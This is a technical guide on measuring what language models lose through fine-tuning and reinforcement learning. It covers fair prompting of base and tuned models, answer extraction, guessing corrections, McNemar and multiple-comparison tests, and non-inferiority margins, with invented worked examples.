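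One objection is that a large k rewards guessing. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing uniformly at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also sound. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at large k. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, so the result depends on how well that model can judge mathematics.

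*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, argues that earlier training runs were too short and too narrow. After longer training on more varied tasks, its model solved some problems on which the base model had failed in every attempt. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve new problems, but repeated failure doesn't prove that the base model couldn't solve them. A model with a 0.2% chance of success on each attempt fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

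Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on obscure facts it had failed to recall. They then tested it on other facts it had failed to recall, ones that were common in pretraining text. Its accuracy on these rose from 0% to 10.1%, compared with 0.96% after SFT on the same training facts. Because none of the test facts were in the fine-tuning data, the researchers concluded that the model had become better at recalling knowledge it already had.

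This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view. Zhang and colleagues counted a fact as inaccessible if the model got it wrong three times. A model with a 20% chance of answering correctly on each attempt will fail all three 51% of the time, so it may have been able to produce many of the recovered facts with more attempts. The experiment also didn't measure whether the model lost other facts.

Khalil and Mourad's results suggest that instruction tuning narrows the range of answers somewhat. They recorded the most frequent answer and also how often the correct answer appeared at least once in the 8 to 12 samples. The latter figure fell from 95% with the base model to 69% with the tuned one for gemma-3-27b, but only from 82% to 77% for gemma-2-27b. They infer that the Gemma 3 model forgot facts. But an answer with a 5% chance of appearing in any one sample would be missing from all 12 more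 than half the time, so the facts may only have become rarer in the model's output.

Published results do not establish how often reinforcement learning removes solutions altogether. An evaluator can check a particular pair of models by plotting pass@k for several values of k and listing the problems that only one model solved at the largest k. Sampling again on those problems will show whether the difference persists. If the tuned model no longer solves 12 problems but solves 15 new ones, its range has shifted rather than simply narrowed or widened.

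### Finding rare skills that nobody listed

The methods so far require someone to name the skill first. One way to find other skills to test is to list the ways knowledge can be rare. Badhe and colleagues sort rare knowledge by language, culture, specialist field and time. Their survey gives examples that an ordinary test plan could miss. Models often fail reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English that they can solve in standard English, and they do worse on Indian-language messages written in Latin letters than on the same messages in native script. Other examples include local court rules, rare diseases, and historical events that few modern web pages mention.

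Official catalogues are a convenient source of questions on specialist knowledge. Zhang and colleagues made a 94-question test from the International Patent Classification, and Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used two biomedical vocabularies with thousands of terms each. The answers are easy to check, but a model may get too few right before fine-tuning for the test to measure a loss. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially got only 22 of 800 identifiers (2.8%) right in one of those vocabularies.

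An evaluator can also search for losses without writing questions. The steps are:

1. Take a large, varied sample of documents, including unusual ones such as knitting patterns, chess games and letters in dialect.
2. Compute the average log probability per token that each model gives to each document.
3. Subtract the tuned model's value from the base model's, and group similar documents.
4. Look for groups where the difference is unusually large, and write proper test questions for the skills they involve.

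Suppose the difference is about 0.1 for most documents but 0.5 for knitting patterns. The evaluator could then ask both models to complete a pattern or find a mistake in one. The difference alone doesn't show that the skill was lost, because a chat model may give raw documents a lower probability simply because it was fine-tuned on conversations. Comparing probabilities can also miss the loss of a skill that affects only a few words in each document.

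A large pass@k test can provide further leads. If the base model sometimes solves a problem and the tuned model never does, the evaluator can look for what such problems have in common. Any pattern needs testing on new problems.

### Checking the answer key

Questions that test rare skills or knowledge are more likely to have faulty answers, because fewer people can spot the mistakes. Even popular benchmarks have many faults. For example, OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, are broken.

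Faulty tasks can make a loss look smaller. If 30% of tasks reject every correct solution, and a model's score on the other tasks falls from 50% to 40%, its overall score falls only from 35% to 28%.

Errors in the answer key can also create an apparent loss. In the earlier example with frequency bins, the base model answered 80 of the 500 rarest questions correctly and the tuned model 60. Suppose the key contains a common mistake on ten of those questions, and the base model makes the same mistake but the tuned model does not. Half of the apparent loss of 20 answers would then be an improvement.

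Other faults come from the marking rules. Khalil and Mourad had to merge "Robert Caro" with "Robert A. Caro" in lists of prize winners because the official scorer would have counted them as two people. Facts also go out of date, so their prompts asking whether someone was alive specified the date as 1 July 2026.

Checking every question may take too long, but an expert can check all the questions on which the two models' results differ, plus a random sample of the rest. The expert should not know which model gave which answer, and should check gained answers as carefully as lost ones, because removing only the false losses would make the tuned model look better than it is.

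## Giving the base model and the tuned model a fair test

The same prompt can test different skills in a base model and a tuned model. Suppose the prompt is a geography question with four lettered options and nothing else. A chat model usually picks an option, but a base model continues the document, so it may write a second question instead of answering the first. The base model then appears to lack geography knowledge, and tuning appears to have improved a skill that it may have weakened.

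### Worked examples and chat templates

A base model can pick up the answer format from worked examples in the prompt. If the prompt contains three questions, each followed by a line such as "Answer: C", the model will usually answer a fourth in the same format. Developers tune a chat model on conversations in a fixed template, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. A prompt without the template is a kind of text the chat model rarely saw in tuning, but the base model may not have learned to use the markers.

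Harmon and colleagues therefore told chat models to think step by step and write the letter of their answer on the last line, while they gave base models solved examples. Five of their benchmarks had no solutions to use as examples, so they generated some and checked that none came from the test questions.

They also tried giving base models the chat prompts, to see how much the choice mattered. Some of these models, such as Qwen2.5-Coder, had been further pretrained on code or mathematics. This extra training appeared to have caused a lot of forgetting when the models were given chat prompts, but much less when they were given worked examples. When asked who was president of the United States, a coding model might reply and then write code, sometimes with the answer inside the code.

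The smaller loss, measured with worked examples, isn't necessarily the right one, because the examples can show a model how to approach a problem as well as how to present the answer. Anyone who used the coding model without examples would also face the larger loss. But the comparison shows that a forgetting score is hard to interpret unless you know the prompt.

### Room to reason

Models usually do better at mathematics and logic when they write out their reasoning first, so both models need the same chance to do this. On MMLU, Harmon and colleagues let chat models reason but had base models answer straight away. Seven of the nine tasks in their "Math" group come from MMLU, and they report substantial gains from instruction tuning in that group. Some of those gains may be due to the written reasoning, which could also have hidden some losses.

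Long answers can also create an apparent loss. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) tuned reasoning models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. The tuned models they tested are products of their own employer, Sophea AI. They compared each tuned model with the vendor's released version, which had already been through post-training, so their results don't measure losses from a base model.

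The researchers found a deficit in common sense, which they put at 3.0 points, in all 12 tuned versions. They then asked the same 300 questions but told the models to reply with only a letter, and the tuned models were 1.7 points ahead. They concluded that the tuned models had never lost the ability and that the deficit came from answering at length.

This counts against a general loss of common sense, but "12 of 12" is weaker evidence than twelve independent results would be, because the twelve versions came from at most four original models and answered the same questions. On 300 questions, a lead of 1.7 points is only about five answers. Someone who lets the tuned model reason at length will still get the worse answers.

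A letter-only prompt doesn't suit every skill. On logic questions with three possible answers, it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

Evaluators also need to check that a model reasoned when it was supposed to and not otherwise. One of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's training recipes produced a model that gave no reasoning on 23.6% of questions when asked to think. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote out reasoning on all 1,000 questions even with reasoning switched off. In another case, the software turned reasoning off by default when it filled in the chat template. The researchers spent four hours generating answers without reasoning and saved them under a name indicating that reasoning was on. They noticed only because 1.1% of the answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 24% in an earlier run.

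A length limit can cut off a model's reasoning before it reaches an answer. With a limit of 1,536 tokens, Alibaba's original Qwen model failed to finish 670 of 1,000 questions and scored 20.8%. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it scored 77.2%. The version tuned on Greek usually needed only about a third as many tokens, so the shorter limit would have made tuning look like a large improvement. The same limit can also be more restrictive in one language than another, since these models need 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word in Greek as in English.

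### Option probabilities or written answers

For multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can avoid some of these problems by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options, because there is no written answer to cut off or misread. But the usual form of this test doesn't let the model reason first, and it measures probabilities that users never see.

Scoring a model by the probabilities it gives to the answer options can also be sensitive to its habits of answering. Kirouane and Petrocheilos scored gpt-oss-20b this way on five English tests, and its average fell from 75.7% to 68.0% after tuning. They then trained a version on the same data plus about 2% extra examples that gave the answer in the requested form without any reasoning. That version averaged 76.7%. Such a small addition is unlikely to have restored much lost knowledge, so most of the fall probably came from a change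 in how the model answers. The model wrote nothing during the test, but a model that has learned to start with an explanation may give less informative probabilities to a bare letter. Some of the recovery could also be due to chance, because Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that retraining with a different random seed can shift accuracy by several points.

An evaluation should score both models the same way, either on their written answers or on the probabilities they assign to the answer options, and preferably on both. If a loss appears in the written answers but not in the option probabilities, the tuned model may still rank the right option highest but have trouble reasoning its way to it or presenting it.

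### Stopping and sampling

After answering a question, a base model often generates another question and answers that too. If the marking program takes the last answer in the text, it will mark the answer to the generated question instead of the original one. Harmon and colleagues prevented this with stop sequences, which are strings that end the output when they appear. But a stop sequence that suits a base model, such as a line break, can cut off a chat model's reply too early.

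Temperature can make tuning look more helpful than it was. Suppose a base model gives the right one-token answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, and the tuned model gives them 0.95 and 0.05. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable token, so both are right every time. At a temperature of 1, the base model is right 60% of the time and the tuned model 95%. At 0.6, the setting that Harmon and colleagues used, the figures are about 66% and 99%. Both models rank the right answer first, so the gap at these higher temperatures shows that the tuned model is more consistent, not that the base model lacks the knowledge.

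Other sampling settings can affect one model far more than the other. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tried a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less probable once they have appeared. The penalty lowered the original model's score by 0.4 points and the tuned model's by 9.7. They suspect the tuned model's repetitions were a useful part of its reasoning.

### Reading the answer

The program that extracts an answer from a model's text can create a false difference between the two models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked for a final line such as "The answer is B", but their first program ignored that line and took the last option mentioned anywhere. If a model chose B and then explained why C was wrong, the program recorded C. This penalized the wordier original model and, on one test, gave the tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points. The advantage disappeared when the program looked for the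 requested line first.

The program also misread Greek numbers. In Greek, 17.500 means seventeen and a half thousand, and 3,5 means three and a half. The program read the first as 17.5 and the second as 35. On one mathematics test, this led it to mark correct answers wrong, though only five in 1,100. A skill in another language can therefore seem to decline because the tuned model has learned to write numbers as native speakers do.

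Harmon and colleagues found other answers that a program could easily misjudge. When the options were numbers, some models trained to reason about code gave the number instead of its letter. Others put their answers inside Python code. The researchers acknowledge that the forgetting they measured in these models depends heavily on how answers are extracted.

Preference tuning can cause the same problem. In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) propose RoPO, a method for reducing the damage done by DPO. They first trained Llama 3 8B on eight sets of common-sense questions, then on conversations, and finally on preference pairs. Average accuracy on the eight tests was 85.0% after the first step. After preference tuning, it was 83.8% with DPO, 76.2% with KTO (a related method) and 70.4% with R-DPO, which adds a penalty for length.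 The researchers read some of the replies and found models giving the content of an option instead of its label, or saying "Sorry, I don't know."

They did not count these replies, and they treat the lower scores as evidence of forgotten knowledge. But one result suggests that much of the loss came from the form of the answers. The R-DPO model scored 25.3% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. A model that had forgotten every relevant fact but still answered yes or no would get around half right by guessing.

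### Unreadable answers and refusals

Kirouane and Petrocheilos show how much can depend on answers that don't follow the format. The table gives their results for Alibaba's Qwen model on Greek questions. The last two columns include only the answers that had the requested final line. (The logic score is the average accuracy over three kinds of question, so guessing would score about 33%.)

| Test | Original model | Tuned model | Tuned answers without the requested line | Original, requested line only | Tuned, requested line only |
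|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.9 | 83.3 | 18.2% | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Common sense | 82.4 | 75.8 | 22.9% | 82.8 | 78.8 |
| Logic | 42.6 | 37.3 | 46.3% | 42.7 | 39.5 |

Among properly formatted answers, the loss in mathematics nearly disappears, but the loss in common sense only shrinks from 6.6 points to 4.0. This suggests that format alone doesn't explain the earlier deficit.

These last two columns need some caution because they don't compare the models on the same questions. If the tuned model tends to omit the final line when a problem is hard, leaving out those answers inflates its score. It is safer to calculate the best and worst cases. For common sense, the tuned model's score would be about 61% if every answer without the requested line were wrong and about 84% if every one were right. The original model's range is only 82% to 83%. The loss could therefore be anything from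 zero to about 22 points, and narrowing that range would require reading the badly formatted answers.

The evaluation should also count refusals separately. Suppose neither model has learned the answers to 100 four-option questions. A base model that guesses will get about 25 right, while a tuned model that replies "I don't know" will get none. The tuned model scores about 25 points lower, although it has lost no knowledge and its replies are more honest.

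### Questions that favour the tuned model

The questions can also make a test unfair. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a commercial model to translate school mathematics problems into Greek, and models from the same family had written much of their training data. The original Qwen model scored 95.6% on 250 problems translated by people but only 90.7% on the machine translations. One tuned version scored 94.0% on the human translations and 95.1% on the machine translations, probably because tuning had fitted it to that model family's style of Greek. Testing only on the machine translations would have made tuning look beneficial, even though the original model did slightly better on the human translations.

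In their logic test, 175 of the 450 questions shared a 13-word sequence with the training data. Removing such questions changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. Leaked questions can easily hide a loss of skill, because the tuned model may remember answers that it can no longer work out.

### Tests with no fair version for a base model

Worked examples are a poor solution when a test measures how a model behaves by default. TruthfulQA, for instance, tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. If the prompt includes four examples that correct a myth, the base model will probably correct the myth in the test question too, so the score partly reflects the examples. Without them, the base model may not answer, or may continue in the style of a website that the question resembles. Safety tests have the same problem, since a few examples of refusals can teach a base model to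 refuse.

Harmon and colleagues therefore left TruthfulQA and SaladBench, a safety benchmark, out of every comparison that involved a base model. They suggest that future work try examples that show the question-and-answer format without real content. This might help with the format, but even an empty template implies a kind of document. For example, a neat list of questions and answers suggests a more careful author than a forum post does.

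A base model's behaviour depends on the document it is continuing, so it has no single default to compare with the assistant's. Evaluators can still compare default behaviour between two chat models, such as the versions before and after preference tuning. They can also test whether a base model can tell true statements from false ones when given examples, but this measures ability and should be scored separately from default behaviour.

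### A protocol for comparing the models

No single prompt is fair to both models, so the evaluator should test each one in several ways:

1. Write down a short list of settings before testing. It might include the plain question, worked examples, the chat template (for models that have one), and the template with worked examples, each with and without reasoning. Give both models about the same number of settings, since every extra attempt is another chance of a lucky score.

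2. Set aside some questions from each slice and use them to choose the best setting for each model. Choosing on the final test questions would inflate the scores. If five settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best of the five on 250 questions would look about three points better than it really was. Make the choice separately for each slice, since a prompt that works for common sense may fail for logic.

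3. Run the remaining questions with the chosen setting and with the default one, which for a deployed assistant is the prompt that its users' questions will actually arrive in. Report both results.

4. Sort the answers into correct, wrong, unreadable and refused. Count answers that hit the length limit as unreadable, but record how many there were.

5. Have someone read a sample of the unreadable answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the program is rejecting good answers, correct it and mark both models again.

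6. Save the exact text that each model received, including the template. Before comparing new results with old ones, rerun a model whose score is already known. This is how Kirouane and Petrocheilos caught the setting that had switched off reasoning.

Suppose the results for one slice are as follows:

| Model and setting | Correct | Wrong | Unreadable | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain question | 38% | 22% | 40% | 0% |
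| Base, worked examples (best) | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0% |
| Tuned, template only (default) | 58% | 24% | 8% | 10% |
| Tuned, template and examples (best) | 67% | 27% | 1% | 5% |

Without worked examples, the tuned model appears to be 20 points better than the base model. With each model at its best, the tuned model is 3 points worse, and this comparison is more relevant to whether tuning damaged the skill. The 12-point gap between the tuned model's default score and the base model's best score matters more to a company that will deploy the tuned model without examples. That gap comes entirely from unreadable answers and refusals, because the tuned model gives fewer wrong answers by default than the base model does at its best. The company might be able to close much of the gap with a better prompt. Each model's best score is only a lower limit on what it can do, because a setting nobody tried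 might have worked better.

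## Counting lost answers and deciding which losses are real

After a fair test of both models, each question has two results, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. An evaluator can then count how many answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right. But some answers change even when the underlying skill has not, so these counts alone do not show that the model lost a skill.

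### Four outcomes for each question

Harmon and colleagues sort questions into four outcomes. The model can be right both times (1→1), wrong both times (0→0), right and then wrong (1→0, a lost answer), or wrong and then right (0→1, a gained answer). For N questions they define

F = lost answers / N

BT = gained answers / N

where F stands for forgetting and BT for backward transfer. The change in accuracy is BT − F. The table gives the counts for the invented 1,000-question example.

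| Skill | Questions | Lost | Gained | Net change | F | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 400 | 20 | 52 | +32 | 5.0% | 91.7% |
| General knowledge | 300 | 30 | 33 | +3 | 10.0% | 85.7% |
| Reading | 200 | 12 | 14 | +2 | 6.0% | 92.5% |
| Low-resource language | 60 | 16 | 4 | −12 | 26.7% | 55.6% |
| Obscure facts | 40 | 11 | 3 | −8 | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| **All questions** | 1,000 | 89 | 106 | +17 | 8.9% | 86.6% |

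*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) uses retention, the share of initially correct answers that stay correct. Retention is more useful than F for comparing slices on which the model had different initial accuracy, because a model that was right on 10% of questions can't lose correct answers on more than 10% of the questions.

Lost and gained answers can cancel almost exactly in real models too. Cho and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 medical questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. It lost 3.56% of the answers and gained 3.61%, so its mean accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points.

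Harmon and colleagues count lost answers because knowing one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. That is a good reason to look at them, but noise makes F too high on average, because every random loss adds to it. The net change doesn't have this problem because random gains and losses tend to cancel out.

### Correcting for guesses

Lucky guesses are one source of this noise. To correct for them, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer to a multiple-choice question or guesses evenly among the k options. If its accuracy is a, lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all its answers. At 80% accuracy on four-option questions, 6.7% of its answers are lucky guesses, so it knows the answer to 73.3% of the questions.

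They estimate the losses due to chance as

F_chance = [(1 − a_before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − a_after)

The first factor is the share of questions the model guessed correctly before tuning, and the second is its error rate afterwards. The corrected figure is F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative. The correction for gained answers works the same way and subtracts the same amount.

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and no answers change from wrong to right. F is 10% and F_chance is (0.2/3) × 0.3, or 2%. Subtracting F_chance from F leaves 8%. Harmon and colleagues use this example in their October 2025 paper but give the result as about 6%, which seems to be an arithmetic error. Their ICLR 2026 version has the same figure.

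They also calculate a ceiling, the largest loss that is possible once lucky guesses are excluded:

F_max = (k × a_before − 1) / (k − 1)

or zero if that is negative. With four options, the ceiling is 73.3% for a model that starts at 80% and only 6.7% for one that starts at 30%. A corrected loss of 5% would be modest for the first model but three quarters of what the second one knew. The ceiling for gained answers uses a_after in place of a_before.

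The correction is too small when a model's knowledge hasn't changed. Suppose accuracy stays at 80% and the model makes fresh guesses on the 26.7% of questions it doesn't know. It guesses right and then wrong on 0.267 × 1/4 × 3/4, or 5%, of all questions. The formula subtracts only (0.2/3) × 0.2, or 1.3%, and counts the remaining 3.7% as forgetting, because it applies the overall error rate of 20% to the questions the model had guessed correctly. The model will get three quarters of those wrong when it guesses again.

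If a model with accuracy a on k-option questions keeps the same knowledge but guesses again where it doesn't know the answer, (1 − a)/k of all answers change from right to wrong. The formula subtracts (1 − a)²/(k − 1), which is the same amount only if the model guesses every answer or knows every answer. With four options, the gap is largest at an accuracy of 62.5%, where the formula gives 4.7% forgetting even though the model has forgotten nothing.

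The fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% shows another problem. If the model knows or guesses as assumed, the share of questions it knows fell from 73.3% to 60%, a loss of 13.3 points. Accuracy fell by only 10 points because the model now guesses some of the forgotten answers correctly. Fresh guessing would also produce gained answers, so an evaluator should expect about 15% of answers to be lost and 5% gained, rather than 10% lost and none gained. The formula would then leave 13%, which is nearly right only because two errors happen to offset each other.

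The correction can also be too large. A model that tends to pick option C when it is unsure may make the same guess before and after tuning. Such guesses cause no lost answers, but the formula still subtracts some. Evaluators should therefore treat the corrected figure as a rough estimate and report F beside it.

Harmon and colleagues checked the correction with a stricter count. They ran each test at least three times and counted an answer as lost only if two runs before tuning were both right and two runs after it were both wrong. Across their sub-benchmarks, this count correlated strongly with the corrected figure. The two measures therefore rank the sub-benchmarks similarly, but the corrected figure could still be too high on all of them. In the example with steady accuracy of 80%, the stricter count would report about 1.1% forgetting instead of 3.7%. The stricter count ignores questions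 on which the runs disagree, so it can miss a decline from usually right to usually wrong.

### Answers that change without any tuning

Answers also vary when a model writes them by random sampling. If a model solves a question 70% of the time, the chance that it is right on one run and wrong on the next is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. On 100 such questions, an unchanged model would lose about 21 answers and gain about 21.

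*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest that shows how many verdicts can change between runs while the total stays nearly the same. Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items on the first run and 8 on the second, but seven of the 18 verdicts changed. On another set of 20 flawed items, where it rejected only one or two per run, 19 verdicts stayed the same.

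People who test students have the same problem. *Interpreting gains and losses in conceptual test using Item Response Theory* (2015) recommends first working out what gains and losses would appear if students took a test twice and learned nothing in between. An evaluator can easily measure this for a language model by running the base model twice with the same settings and comparing the two sets of answers.

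Suppose an evaluator runs the base model twice on the general-knowledge questions, and the second run loses 10 correct answers and gains 10. The 30 losses and 33 gains after tuning are then far more than sampling would explain, even though accuracy hardly changed. The evaluator should check whether the 30 lost answers have something in common. If the second run of the base model instead loses 29 and gains 31, sampling alone could explain the changes after tuning.

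Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the variation between runs, but it doesn't make every lost answer meaningful. When two options are almost tied, a tiny change in the parameters can reverse their order. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) made 1,707 comparisons between original models and compressed versions, which store their parameters less precisely to save memory. The median share of questions whose result changed was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. These results show how easily answers can flip, though the changes are not all noise, because compression can damage knowledge.

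An evaluator can reduce sampling noise by running each question several times and averaging the results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from which questions were chosen. Their variances add up to the total variance. Averaging repeated answers reduces only prediction noise, but Wang finds that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise when two models answer the same questions.

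Wang's example uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them. If an evaluator ignores that both models answered the same problems, the difference between their scores must reach about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

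Suppose both models solve each of the 60 language questions 70% of the time. The difference between their scores has a standard error of 8.4 points with one run each and 2.6 points with ten. But ten runs still cover only those 60 questions, so they can't show whether the model would do equally well on 60 others.

### Testing one skill

McNemar's test is the usual way to decide whether lost answers outnumber gained ones by more than chance would explain. It uses only the lost and gained answers. If tuning did not change the model's ability on a slice, each of these answers is as likely to be a gain as a loss.

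In the language slice, 16 of the 20 changed answers are losses. The probability of a fair coin landing heads 16 or more times in 20 tosses is 0.0059. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.012, which means that tuning with no effect would produce a result this uneven about once in 85 comparisons.

For obscure facts, 11 of the 14 changed answers are losses, and the p-value is 0.057. The score fell by 20 points, as much as the language score did, but with only 40 questions the loss is unproven. If we treat the number of changed answers as fixed at 14, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly no change to a loss of 32 points. It makes sense to collect more questions. If 40 new ones showed the same pattern, there would be 22 lost answers and 6 gained in total, and the p-value would be 0.004.

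The same test on all 1,000 questions compares 89 lost answers with 106 gained. Its p-value is about 0.25, so the overall improvement of 1.7 points is not significant either.

A difference of several points can still be inconclusive. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) compares two ways of prompting models and reports a gap of 4.5 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The gap came from 16 changed answers in one direction and 7 in the other, with a p-value of 0.095.

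McNemar's test needs a file that links each question's results from both models. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) saved 5,000 results for each condition it compared but didn't link them across conditions, so it couldn't use the test.

The test also assumes that the questions are independent. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses it to compare a Yiddish model with Llama word by word. Words in the same sentence share a context, so a model that misreads the sentence may get several of them wrong. The words therefore provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent questions would. Five questions about one passage have the same problem. The evaluator can account for this dependence by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole passages and recalculating the change each time.

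An evaluator who cares only about losses can use a one-sided test, which counts results in only one direction and here halves the p-value. *ARGORA* (2026) uses a one-sided test because its hypothesis is that a method corrects more answers than it spoils. For obscure facts, the p-value would drop to 0.029. But the evaluator must choose the direction before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards doubles the rate of false alarms.

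### Testing several skills at once

The example has five tests, which gives chance five opportunities to produce a false alarm. There are several ways to allow for this.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, so with five tests each p-value must be at most 0.01. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next smallest with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit.

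The Benjamini–Hochberg method is instead meant to keep the expected share of false alarms among the accepted differences below 5%. It compares the i-th smallest of m p-values with 0.05 × i/m, finds the largest p-value within its limit, and accepts the corresponding difference and all those with smaller p-values.

| Skill | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
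| Mathematics (gain) | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Low-resource language (loss) | 0.0118 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| Obscure facts (loss) | 0.0574 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| General knowledge | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Reading | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The gain in mathematics is significant under all three methods. The language loss is significant under Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg but not under Bonferroni. The loss of obscure facts is not significant under any of them.

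Researchers use all three corrections with McNemar's test. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) applies Bonferroni to four planned comparisons, *IRTIQA* (2026) applies Holm to comparisons between languages, and *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) applies Benjamini–Hochberg to many pairs of models. Holm is preferable to Bonferroni because it accepts every loss that Bonferroni accepts, and sometimes more, with the same protection against false alarms. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search through many skills, where a false alarm leads only to some further testing.

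The number of slices also affects which losses pass. If the evaluator had tested nine skills and the extra four had shown no clear change, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the language loss would be 0.05 × 2/9, or 0.011, and the loss would no longer pass. This is another reason to choose the slices and the correction method in advance.

### Showing that a skill is intact

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that a skill survived. The test on obscure facts found no significant loss, yet the model may have lost a third of its correct answers or more. To call a skill intact, an evaluator has to show that any loss is smaller than a margin chosen beforehand. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test:

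1. Choose the smallest loss that would matter, such as 3 points.
2. Calculate the change in accuracy and its standard error, √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, where b is the number of lost answers, c the number gained and n the number of questions.
3. Subtract 1.645 standard errors from the change, which gives the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.
4. Call the skill intact if that lower end is above −3 points.

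In the reading slice, the score rose by 1 point with a standard error of 2.5 points, so the lower end of the confidence interval is −3.2 points. For general knowledge, the lower end is −3.4 points. Both are below −3, so neither skill counts as intact with a 3-point margin, even though both scores rose. Mathematics does count as intact, with a lower end of +4.6 points.

The number of questions needed depends on the margin m and on the share d of answers that change in either direction. If the true change is zero, the standard error is √(d/n), and the required number is

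n = (z₁ + z₂)² × d / m²

For a one-sided 5% test, z₁ is 1.645, and for a 90% chance of passing when there is no real loss, z₂ is 1.282. With 15% of answers changing and a 3-point margin, the evaluator needs 8.56 × 0.15/0.0009, or about 1,430 questions. The table gives approximate numbers for other cases.

| Margin | 5% of answers change | 15% change | 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,070 | 3,210 | 6,420 |
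| 3 points | 480 | 1,430 | 2,850 |
| 5 points | 170 | 510 | 1,030 |

A true loss of 1 point would leave only 2 points of a 3-point margin, so the number of questions needed would rise from 1,430 to about 3,200. In the slice of 40 obscure facts, 35% of the answers changed. At that rate, 40 questions can reliably support only a margin of about 27 points, which is too wide to be useful for most purposes.

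The formula comes from Singh, who uses it to plan equivalence tests with an 80% chance of passing. Equivalence tests are stricter than non-inferiority tests because the evaluator must rule out a large gain as well as a large loss. With Singh's settings, two identical models would pass both parts only about 60% of the time, so the published numbers are correct for non-inferiority but too low for equivalence.

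Singh's data also show that a test's difficulty doesn't determine how many questions it needs. Compression typically changed the result on 14% of questions in MMLU but on only 4.8% in GPQA, which is harder. With a 2-point margin and Singh's settings, MMLU needs about 2,160 questions and GPQA about 750. Fine-tuning may change more answers than compression does, so an evaluator should estimate the share of changed answers from a pilot.

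Few claims that two models are equivalent meet this standard. Singh examined 16 such claims about compressed models, from papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None came with a margin set in advance or with per-question results for the tasks it relied on. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) is more careful. It applies a 2-point margin to a set of 1,037 law-school admission questions but not to an official test of 77 questions, which is too small for that margin.

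A wide margin makes an equivalence test easy to pass. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models' scores on Korean and English puzzles with a margin of 10 points, and all 12 models it tested for equivalence passed. Four of them still differed significantly under McNemar's test, by up to 4.8 points. Both results can hold because a real difference can be smaller than the margin, but 4.8 points might matter to someone who uses these models in Korean.

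One way to avoid arguments about the margin is to report the smallest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different kind of score. In the example, that would be 3.2 points for reading and 3.4 for general knowledge. Readers can then decide whether a loss of that size would be acceptable.

### Estimating losses in small slices

An evaluator can use partial pooling to allow for the extra noise in small slices. This method moves each measured change towards the average change across skills, and moves uncertain ones furthest.

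Suppose that earlier comparisons suggest true changes vary between skills with a mean of μ and a standard deviation of τ. If a slice shows a change of D with a standard error of s, the pooled estimate is

w × D + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

With μ = 0 and τ = 8 points, the estimates for the example are:

| Skill | Measured change | Standard error | Weight w | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
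| Mathematics | +8 | 2.1 | 0.94 | +7.5 |
| General knowledge | +1 | 2.6 | 0.90 | +0.9 |
| Reading | +1 | 2.5 | 0.91 | +0.9 |
| Low-resource language | −20 | 7.0 | 0.57 | −11.3 |
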